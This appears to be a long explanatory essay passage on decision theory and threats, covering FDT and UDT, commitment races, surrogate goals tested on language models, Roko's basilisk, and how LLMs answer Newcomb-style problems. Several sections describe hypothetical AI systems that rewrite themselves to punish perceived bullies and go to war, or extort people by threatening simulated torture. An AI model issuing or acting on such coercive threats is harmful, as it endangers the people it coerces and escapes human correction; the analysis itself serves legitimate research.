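The incentives reverse when many potential extorters face a single target, such as a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. Paying one group of hostage-takers encourages the rest, and a group with no other target gains no useful reputation by carrying out its threat.

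## Can such an agent still be threatened by someone who commits first?

In July 2009, Yudkowsky admitted in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* that TDT works only if the agent can treat the other party's behaviour as a function of her own choice. A blackmailer who goes ahead only if he expects payment meets this condition, so an agent can deter him by being someone who would refuse.

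By refusing to pay, an FDT agent can't deter a blackmailer who starts the program regardless of what he expects her to do. If she knows she faces such a blackmailer, she pays the $1,000, as a causal agent would, rather than lose $1,000,000.

Threatening everyone costs the blackmailer $1,000,000 whenever someone refuses, but he would still adopt the policy if it made the agent pay. The table shows the results if the two can predict each other perfectly.

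| | He threatens only people he expects to pay | He threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses everyone | Nobody loses anything | Each loses $1,000,000 |
| She pays only people who would threaten her anyway | Nobody loses anything | She pays him $1,000 |
| She pays everyone | She pays him $1,000 | She pays him $1,000 |

The threatener and the target would each like to commit first. If he knows that she has already committed to refusing everyone, he does best not to threaten her, but if she knows that he has already committed to threatening everyone, she does best to pay.

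If she can't tell the two kinds of blackmailer apart, refusing is better only if fewer than one in a thousand would threaten her regardless. If she can tell them apart, she seems to do best by paying those who would threaten her anyway and refusing the rest. But a blackmailer who foresees this has a reason to become someone who threatens everyone.

### Two agents who each wait for the other

Yudkowsky's difficulty applied to more than blackmail. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent wants to cooperate only if the other player's cooperation depends on hers. If he would cooperate whatever she does, she does better by defecting. The other player reasons the same way about her, so each waits to find out how the other's choice depends on their own.

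If two computer programs that can read each other's code each tried to simulate the other, they would never finish. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* with a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, if it is provable in arithmetic that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the statement itself is provable. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and so would cooperate, which would make the statement true. That implication is provable in arithmetic, so the statement is too. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates,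 and cooperates.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only truths. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which it could exploit by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

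Both players in a prisoner's dilemma can see which bargain they should aim for. Many other games have several possible bargains, and the players disagree about which is best. Yudkowsky's post includes an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves, so all six members of the new majority get more than before. Some other majority can always outbid the current one, and Yudkowsky had no theory of what ideal agents would do.

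### When it pays to be unable to predict

Soares and Fallenstein describe a simpler game, which they credit to Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither gets anything. One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate him perfectly.

The human knows little about UDT except that it predicts people very well. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him and sees that he writes 9. It would get nothing by writing 0 or anything above 1, so it writes 1. The human gets $9, and the agent gets $1 despite being the better predictor. He was right not to ask for $10, because the agent would then have got nothing whatever it wrote, and would have had no reason to write 0.

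Soares and Fallenstein find this result uncomfortable, since an agent shouldn't suffer for being better at predicting. The agent would do better if it were known to insist on $5, because the human would then write 5 too. But the human chooses 9 based on a rough idea of how UDT agents behave, and the agent's simulation shows that he will write it. Once the agent treats the 9 as a fact, insisting on $5 gets it nothing.

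A version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor" has the same structure. The predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, but he knows that it follows UDT and can simulate him. The agent simulates him and learns what he put in box B. It then treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can work this out by general reasoning, so he leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to simulate him would have taken one box and received $1,000,000. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists several discussions of the problem, including one about whether it is fair. By the definitions considered earlier, it is, because the predictor responds only to the choice he foresees.

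The agent could avoid this loss by treating the result of its simulation the way a UDT agent treats the coin in counterfactual mugging, judging its policies by what it believed before it ran the simulation. But it has to do some thinking before it can choose a policy at all, and UDT doesn't specify how much. It may choose badly if it thinks too briefly, but if it thinks too long it may discover that the other player has already written down a 9.

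### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this pressure to settle early could lead to disaster. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, but they are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away her steering wheel, the other has to swerve, but if both do this at once, they crash.

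In this race, an agent "moves first" if she commits before learning what the other has committed to, even if she lives centuries later. All such agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while she still knows little.

In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each think about these races for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies, but they define bullying slightly differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet years later, they go to war.

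These two ideas of fairness can recommend very different splits. Suppose the AIs have $100 to divide, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each, which maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of the most it could use, which is about $67 for the first and $33 for the second. If the first AI insists on $67 and the second insists on $50, each thinks the other is trying to bully it into accepting less than its fair share.

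One objection to worrying about commitment races is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI might do it by changing its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and he asks us to imagine that she could really have committed to it. He once resolved to be updateless, and is now glad he couldn't bind himself to it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

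### Why being updateless doesn't end the race

An updateless agent may still swerve for a driver who has thrown away his steering wheel. She would ignore the discarded wheel if that were the best policy, but whether it is depends on what she believed about other drivers at the start. Suppose a driver gets 5 if she goes straight and the other swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other goes straight, and −100 if they crash.

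Some drivers check her policy before deciding what to do. They swerve if she would hold firm, and throw away their wheels if she would give way. The rest throw away their wheels without checking. If *s* is the proportion who check, holding firm is worth 5*s* − 100(1 − *s*), and giving way is worth −1. So holding firm is better only if *s* is above about 94.3%.

An agent who starts out believing that 95% of drivers check will hold firm. If two such agents meet and neither checks, they crash, even though each followed the policy that looked best given her initial beliefs. Kokotajlo describes going updateless as making many commitments at once, so it is a way of entering the race to commit first.

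A driver in a game of chicken could study other drivers before she settles on a policy. But if she learns that they have already thrown away their steering wheels and takes this into account, she will give way. Someone who commits first can always exploit an agent who responds to anything she learns, but refusing to respond would leave her unable to correct a bad guess. Sensible initial beliefs might help most agents avoid these problems, but UDT doesn't specify what those beliefs should be.

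### Giving in just often enough

An agent can give in to a threat with a probability just low enough to make the threat unprofitable. For example, if two players are dividing $10 in the ultimatum game, the responder might think $5 each is fair but be offered $4. The proposer would keep $6, so the responder accepts slightly less than five times in six. On average the proposer then gets slightly less than the $5 he would have got by offering an even split, while the responder still gets $4 most of the time.

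In the game of Chicken above, the drivers could toss a coin to decide who goes straight. Each would then expect (5 − 1)/2 = 2, which is a natural fair share. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time. The driver who committed then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, slightly less than with the coin. The other driver expects −3.97, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but far better than the −100 from a crash.

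The method works well against the blackmailer who threatens everyone. If his victim pays 99.9% of the time, he gains on average $999 in payments and loses $1,000 when his program runs, for a net loss of $1. The victim loses $1,999 on average, about twice what she would lose by always paying, but the blackmailer no longer has any reason to adopt his policy.

Paying only sometimes, so that threats are unprofitable, works much less well if the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat. Suppose an arsonist demands $1,000 from a car's owner, and would lose $200 by burning the car, which is worth $10,000 to her. To make his threat unprofitable, she can pay at most one time in six. If he burns the car whenever she refuses, she loses $8,500 on average, which is hardly better than losing the car every time.

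The agent also needs to know what the threatener stands to lose, and he has an incentive to exaggerate it. If the arsonist convinced her that burning the car would cost him $1,000,000, she would pay 99.9% of the time and he would make nearly $1,000. Her response also can't deter someone who committed himself before he knew what it would be, although she avoids the worst outcome more often than if she always refused.

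### Bargaining rules that resist threats

Agents can use this method even if they disagree about what is fair. If the first AI in the $100 example thinks the second deserves only $33, it can accept a demand for $50 just under two-thirds of the time. They lose about a third of the money on average, but war is no longer certain.

They would lose less if they agreed on a rule, but some rules reward the ability to do harm. Suppose a man and a woman divide $100 by splitting equally whatever they gain compared with having no deal. If they would both get nothing without a deal, they take $50 each. Now suppose he can commit to destroying $60 of her property if they fail to agree, at a cost of $10 to himself. A deal then saves them $70 as well as giving them $100, so each gains $85. He ends up with $75 and she gets $25.

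If one agent can destroy the other's property, a threat-resistant rule would ignore that ability, and each would still get $50. To apply the rule, the agents have to agree on a baseline for threats and offers, meaning what each would have done without trying to influence the other. If they disagree about the baseline, both can believe they are resisting a threat.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, proposes a rule that limits the damage when agents guess wrong ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). Each side chooses how much of a pie to demand without looking at the other's demand. If the demands overlap, each side destroys whatever the other side takes beyond the share left for it, then destroys another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand.

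If both demand 51%, they end up with 47% each. By the same rule, they would get 20% each if both demanded 60%, and nothing if both demanded two-thirds. The extra punishment is meant to deter greedy demands. Without it, someone could demand 70% in the hope of meeting a pushover, and would still get 49% from anyone who demanded 51%. Under this rule, agents who disagree slightly about what is fair lose only a little, but agents who disagree widely can end up with nothing.

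### Making threats less harmful

Another approach accepts that threats will happen and tries to reduce the harm when someone carries them out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a blog post the following year. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

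*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice tells the agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob could have prepared by making his agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, but Bob is not harmed if the agent refuses.

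A surrogate goal works only if Alice believes that the agent really cares about the money. If both kinds of threat work equally well, she has no reason to switch, so Bob might make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the old kind. Unlike a commitment to refuse, a surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off, so she has little reason to commit before Bob can adopt one.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal and tested them on 101 scenarios. Each scenario came with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and a successful method would make the model give in equally often to both. Instructing the model worked much worse than fine-tuning it (training it further on examples). A three-step procedure did about as well as fine-tuning, with fewer side effects. The model checks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and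 then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. They did the fine-tuning in 2024 on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the results are better evidence that the idea can be implemented than of how a current model would behave.

Surrogate goals are an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) constructs one for a version of Chicken with lower stakes. The players first agree on what they will actually do for each pair of answers, then write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper.

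| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first writes "dare" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second writes "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The better payoffs are possible because the second player has a third option, to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. He would never concede in the original game, because he always does better by swerving. Under the agreement, he concedes unless both write "dare", and the first player compensates him. If only the first player writes "dare", for example, she gives him 3 of her 8 and keeps 5. If both write "dare", they use a random device that makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, which gives each an average of −2.

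Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same dilemma with less at stake. Someone who would have dared before should still dare. The players don't need to agree on who would have won, and disagreement about that is usually what prevents a deal. Two agents who have both bound themselves to dare still collide under the agreement, but they lose much less.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on 50,000 games of each size, with random payoffs. Safe improvements existed much more often than under earlier methods, especially if players could pay each other. But a game often has several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to use. Payments tended to make this bargaining problem harder. Their earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), studied commitments that others can verify only afterwards, and showed that even deciding whether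 a safe improvement exists can be computationally hard.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes "renegotiation" for agents that bargain through programs. The programs make the same demands as they would without renegotiation, but if those demands clash and both programs allow renegotiation, they switch to an outcome that is better for both agents. For example, two AIs might agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

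The 2024 results give conditions under which every agent would choose to take part. They assume that the agents commit independently of one another, so they don't yet cover an agent who announces a commitment first to influence the others. DiGiovanni suspects that the main argument holds without this assumption but hasn't fully checked.

Agents may also demand more because they expect conflict to do little harm. An agent that would otherwise have asked for 50% of a pie might ask for 60%. If the other side then refuses to renegotiate, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. DiGiovanni suggests that agents may have to keep their demands at the level they would have chosen if they had known the other side wouldn't renegotiate.

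### A copy that turns up by luck

An agent can't know whether refusal will deter a threat unless she knows whether the other party's behaviour depends on hers. *Lucky Omega Problem*, a LessWrong post from a research project on commitment races, describes a case in which this is unclear. A programmer submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma on her behalf. Omega picks its opponent at random from all programs up to a certain length. The submitted program is told truthfully whether the opponent is an exact copy of it, but the opponent is always told "yes", even if this is false. Only the programmer's payoff matters.

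The programmer submits a program that reasons about how to get her the best result, and against enormous odds it gets the answer "yes". An FDT agent would cooperate because its copy has the same code and got the same answer, so both will do the same thing, and the programmer gets more if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal agent would also cooperate. Opponents always get "yes" and submitted programs almost never do, so it concludes that it is probably the opponent, whose cooperation helps the programmer.

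But the programmer would have done better to submit a program that always defects. Against most opponents, the reasoning program gets the answer "no" and defects, so the two programs do equally well. If the opponent is the reasoning program, it gets the answer "yes" and cooperates, and the program that always defects gets the highest payoff. The post concludes that a UDT agent should behave as the best program in its place would, and so should defect. If it does, and its opponent is a copy, they both do worse than if they had cooperated.

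The two recommendations come from imagining different changes. An FDT agent imagines its own code giving a different answer, which changes what both players do. In the argument for defecting, a different program takes the agent's place and the opponent stays the same. One commenter thought the choice depended on whether the agent should consider having heard "yes", and that only intuition could settle it. Omega never tried to predict the program, yet by chance the opponent's behaviour matches the program's. As in Slepnev's game, a simple program that ignores its opponent does better than one that reasons carefully.

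### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to create it. It might torment simulations of them, and fear of this punishment would give people a reason to help. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and the idea became notorious as "Roko's basilisk".

The AI doesn't exist when someone decides whether to help create it, so it can't send her a threat. It can influence her only through her prediction of what it will do. By the time it can punish her, she has either helped or not, and punishing her would use resources without changing that. An AI that followed causal decision theory and cared only about being created would therefore not punish her.

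An AI that followed a logical decision theory might punish her if a policy of punishment made her more likely to have helped. For that to happen, she would have to have expected something different if the AI's policy had been different, and she would have to give in when she expects punishment. If she ignores such threats, she is equally likely to help whether or not the AI punishes people, so punishing her uses resources and gains the AI nothing. An AI that can work out how she reasoned will see this, so her policy of ignoring the threat removes the motive for carrying it out, just as refusal does with an ordinary blackmailer.

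Even people who would give in have little to fear, because they can't predict the AI well enough. They don't have its code and couldn't simulate it if they did. Their idea of it comes from a blog post, which would contain the same words whatever the AI eventually did. They are like the human who wrote 9 without being able to see what the UDT agent would write. If some of them help out of fear, the AI has already benefited and has no reason to punish the rest. It also can't make an example of those who refused, the way prosecutors do, because everyone it wanted to influence decided before the punishment began.

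An AI might still punish people who didn't help simply because that is what it does, and ignoring it wouldn't deter it. But one can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people who *did* help. Without a reason to think one is more likely than the other, the two possibilities give nobody a reason to act. If someone built the first kind to frighten people into helping, the builder would be the one making the threat. Builders exist now and can respond to what people do, so refusing to help would remove their reason to build it.

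The threat would be more serious for someone who could predict the AI accurately. In a story from *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, people in 2050 have a friendly superintelligence that simulates how history might have gone. In one simulation they find a hostile AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It tells them that something like it exists elsewhere, and will one day simulate them and torture them if they haven't made paperclips for it. They inspect its code and see that the threat is sincere. Because they can read its code, their prediction depends on its policy, so it can gain by threatening them.

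The post's solution was for people to bind themselves to ignore threats before running any such simulation, so that the hostile AI would foresee that threatening them was useless. A few days later, the post's author found what might be a fatal flaw. People who had bound themselves could do better by making an exception for any threatener who had committed himself without knowing about the exception. He would have made the threat anyway, so giving in spares them the harm without encouraging him. But if everyone makes this exception, threateners benefit from committing themselves without first checking how people will respond, and the race to commit first begins again.

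A commenter had already given a different reason to expect these races to end well. A threatener who can't be reasoned with usually results from an earlier decision by someone who could be reasoned with. If people refuse to give in to all such threateners, anyone considering becoming one has a reason not to. After finding the flaw, the author thought this argument might be right, but only if a fairly simple mind can foresee enough of a more complex mind's reasoning to be deterred by it.

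## Do these cases say anything about real intelligence?

Someone who could simulate a chess champion and predict her every move could beat her every time, but nobody would conclude that she was bad at chess. Sceptics argue that losing to Omega likewise doesn't count against an agent's intelligence, because an adversary with enough power can defeat any mind, as the evil problems show for decision theories.

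Sceptics also doubt that real agents could do the reasoning these theories require. An updateless agent compares policies across every world it considered possible before it observed anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their environment, points out that such agents are smaller than the environment and so can't store even one accurate, detailed model of it. We also know of nothing that predicts people as well as Omega does.

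The sceptics are right about adversaries, but Newcomb's predictor isn't trying to defeat anyone, and the driver in the desert only wants his money. Limits on thinking are a problem for every theory in the dispute, since a follower of CDT also needs probabilities for more outcomes than she could list. The remaining question is how often real agents deal with somebody who predicts them. In the 2012 debate over drnickbone's problems, one commenter thought this mattered more than where to draw the line between fair and unfair problems, and said we should find out which problems people and AI systems will actually face. Until we know, the commenter argued, nobody should permanently fix one formal theory in an AI system, and such systems should be able to go on reasoning about decision theory as people do now.

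### Weak predictors

The June 2025 post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* quotes the science educator Nicky Case in answer to the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too contrived to matter. Case observes that people constantly try to predict whether someone would cheat if nobody could catch or punish them, which is the same judgement the driver in the desert has to make.

Such predictions are often poor, but some of these problems don't require good ones. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing is the better policy if Newcomb's predictor is right slightly more than half the time, and a driver who judges faces slightly better than chance gives an FDT agent enough reason to keep its promise to pay. With blackmail, however, the smaller the demand, the more accurate the blackmailer has to be before refusing is the better policy, so a mediocre judge of character rarely gives an agent enough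 reason to refuse a small demand.

People also tend to predict each other by type. A LessWrong user who couldn't remember ever writing about Newcomb's problem asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to guess what they would do. It gave an 80% chance of one-boxing, based mostly on the people the user associates with. An FDT agent might well take both boxes against a predictor like that, just as she might against one that relies on nationality. People's predictions of one another therefore support FDT only when they come from working through the other person's reasoning.

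Programs are better candidates, because anyone who has a program's code can run it and see what it does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that AI agents already meet others that run on the same language model, partly because users choose from the same few leading models. Exact copies are rarer, since the two agents would also need the same instructions and the same software around the model.

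A forecaster can predict an agent fairly well without its code. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Cuhel, Za and Panos, analyses more than 200,000 decisions that seven models made in strategic games. Given a model's choices in only five to ten scenarios, their method accounts for about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones. This is far less accurate than Omega, but Newcomb's problem doesn't require much accuracy.

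### Choosing between $5 and $10

An agent can run into a similar difficulty without a predictor. *Embedded Agency* describes a program that must take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own code and looks for a proof that taking the $5 gives it more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

The program would take the $5 if it could prove the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". It would then not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first half is true, so the whole statement would be true. The program can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem, which also makes two FairBots cooperate, then implies that the statement is provable. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

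Nobody would build a shopping assistant this way, but the example bears on the dispute over FDT. Critics object that an FDT agent has to imagine her own decision function giving an answer it doesn't give. This program has the same problem without Omega being involved, simply because it has too much information about itself.

Adding a little uncertainty often doesn't help. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that always takes the left-hand path and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to end badly and keeps going left. A better remedy is to make the agent try each action now and then. If it sometimes takes the $10, it can learn that a $10 note is worth $10.

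### What trial and error teaches

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. A *value-based* learner estimates how much reward each action brings, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines how these learners behave when the reward also depends on their policy, which here includes how likely they are to take each action.

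Bell and colleagues give the practical example of a self-driving car. Suppose a company tests two driving styles by making its car careful or aggressive at random each day. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both. Careful days lead to fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so the company makes all its cars careful. Drivers then learn that these cars always give way, and start cutting in front of them. The test couldn't predict this because it measured the effect of single careful days, not of a reputation for care. Bell and colleagues cite reports that people do bully cautious self-driving cars.

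In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the learner will one-box, but can't foresee which choice it will make on a given occasion. He fills the opaque box with probability *p*. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. One-boxing therefore averages 10*p*, and two-boxing averages 10*p* + 5. The learner's overall average is

*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*.

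The agent does best by always one-boxing, which earns 10 each time. But whatever *p* is, the agent finds that two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, so it two-boxes more and more, and its average earnings fall towards 5.

Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if, given that the agent follows it, no other action has a higher expected reward than the ones it takes. They prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, that policy must be ratifiable. Otherwise the learner would eventually find that another action was better and switch. In their version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the learner can't settle on the best policy. A learner that stops experimenting can still settle on it, because it may never find out that two-boxing gives more reward.

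Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death knows how likely the traveller is to choose each city but can't foresee the choice itself. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always picks its current favourite, apart from rare experiments, can't settle on this even split. A learner that shifts its probabilities gradually can find the right mixture in a similar problem, if it reduces its randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also tried a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss is ten times as large as a win, against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities. In five runs, the learner kept changing its favourite, and each cycle took longer than the last.

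Suppose a blackmailer can see how likely a learner is to pay, and sends it a letter with that probability. Each time a letter comes, the learner loses $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses. While the learner is still experimenting, it will sometimes pay, so letters keep coming, and each one gives it more evidence that paying is better. The theorem implies that it can't settle on refusing as long as letters keep coming, even though a learner that always refused would never get one.

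This is not clear support for CDT, because the same learner one-boxes if the predictor can foresee each actual choice, including experiments. If such a predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing pays far more on average. The learner does not reason about causes. It follows the average payoffs, which favour two-boxing only when the predictor fails to foresee its experiments. The result also depends on whether the learner evaluates single actions or whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that evaluate whole policies learn whichever one pays best.

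So the theorem describes what a common training method produces, and engineers should worry about it whichever theory is right. It doesn't settle whether a rational agent would two-box. Causal theorists can say that the learner has discovered the truth, since two-boxing yields 5 more on each occasion, and their opponents can reply that it loses 5 on average by acting on this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a different design, in which agents include themselves in their model of the world and so treat their own plans as evidence about what similar agents will do. Such an agent can have reason to cooperate with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma.

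### Evolution and relative success

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, has FDT compete against CDT and EDT in a simulated population. Topper would rather adopt whichever theory best maximises expected utility than get into "philosophical squabbles" about which one makes the most metaphysical sense. FDT also performs well in Topper's analysis of more ordinary game theory problems.

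Evolution is an unreliable way to settle the matter because agents can spread by doing better than their neighbours without doing well. Suppose 90% of a population one-box and the rest two-box. If a perfect predictor examines each agent separately, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000, so one-boxers multiply. Now suppose the predictor fills the box according to the choice of a random member of the population, as in one of drnickbone's problems. One-boxers then average $900,000 and two-boxers average $901,000, so two-boxers multiply until almost nobody one-boxes and everyone is left with about $1,000. Which theory wins therefore depends on whom the predictor examines, and the experimenter decides that when writing the simulation.

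Training a language model can have the same effect. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi plays against another instance of itself with the same instructions. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

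For each prompt, the experimenters collected 16 answers and graded each by the average score it would get against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07, so training pushes the model towards defection. Each answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected, but the grading only compares answers within the same group.

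### Measuring intelligence when the environment can simulate the agent

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to score an agent's intelligence without deciding in advance which problems matter. They add up how well it does in every computable environment, and give simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. The environments respond only to what the agent has done, so Newcomb's predictor isn't among them. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Samuel Alexander and co-authors, widens the sum to "extended environments", which can simulate the agent and respond to what it *would* do. An agent's total over these environments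 is its "universal self-reflection intelligence".

Most of the predictors in this debate fit such a measure. An extended environment can reward an agent for what it would have done if a coin had landed the other way, or for what it would do in a Newcomb's problem it never faces. Omicron, who hits causal decision theorists with a sledgehammer whatever they choose, does not fit. If the measure represents an agent only by what it would do in each situation, no environment can treat two agents differently when they would always act alike. But Omicron could simulate Newcomb's problem and hit whoever takes both boxes. He would then hit nearly all the same agents, but he would be punishing a disposition, which the measure allows.

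Adding up so many environments also means that losing to one all-powerful adversary barely affects an agent's score, which gives the sceptics some of what they want. A program that punishes two-boxers is about as long as one that punishes one-boxers, so the two get about the same weight and roughly cancel out. An environment that rewards an agent only for doing something its simulation didn't do lowers the score of every agent that can't randomise, without favouring any theory.

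However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could give hostile predictors more weight by choosing a language in which their programs are short. Even in a sensible language, the weights reflect how simple an environment is, not how often anyone will meet it. The measure avoids the 2012 commenter's question by fixing the weights in advance. No one can calculate an agent's exact score either, because no program can compute K for every environment.

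### What language models say

The simplest test is to ask language models what they would do. Every model in the June 2025 post chose one box. In early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reported the same answer from seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2. Those that answered the smoking version of the gum problem all chose to smoke. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, though a sophisticated evidential agent might also do both. The 2026 test was informal, with only a few questions per model.

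The author also asked whether the models would switch if the big prize fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001. Only DeepSeek and Kimi did, and the post suggests that models which switch weren't reasoning from principle. But DeepSeek's arithmetic was right. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing averages $990.99 and two-boxing averages $1,010.01, so an FDT agent should two-box as well. One-boxing is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok worked out the same averages and one-boxed anyway. Claude said that the structure of the problem hadn't changed and that switching would be a mistake, but switching is a mistake only if the predictor is nearly perfect.

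DTBench, a larger test from 2024, separates what a model understands from what it favours. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes its multiple-choice questions about accurate predictors and near-copies, of which 407 have correct answers and 130 ask about the model's own attitudes. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the first set right, compared with 40% for random guessing, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Some models do much worse when they have to apply CDT. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, reports scores of 93.8% on questions about EDT and 48.7% on questions about CDT. A model with scores like these might appear to favour EDT only because it gets CDT wrong, but this can't explain the attitudes of a model that gets nearly everything right.

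Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its more capable models tend to favour EDT over CDT. DTBench can't show much about whether those models favour FDT, because EDT and FDT agree on most of its questions. When the Kimi experimenters asked directly which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

These answers shouldn't be counted as endorsements of FDT. The models were trained on text from LessWrong, and some of the 2025 answers called the predictor "Omega", as its users do. In a 2020 survey, about 39% of professional philosophers would take both boxes, so the models aren't simply repeating expert opinion. Their answers may reflect the better argument, or the views of the people who write most about the subject online. The answers can also change with the wording of the prompt. A LessWrong commenter found that Claude Fable 5 took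 both boxes by default but only one when told to ignore what philosophers think.

### What language models do

Kundu and colleagues instead tested behaviour by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

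| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from 0% to 100%, and reached 100% at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reached 70% at a score of 80%, then fell to 0% |
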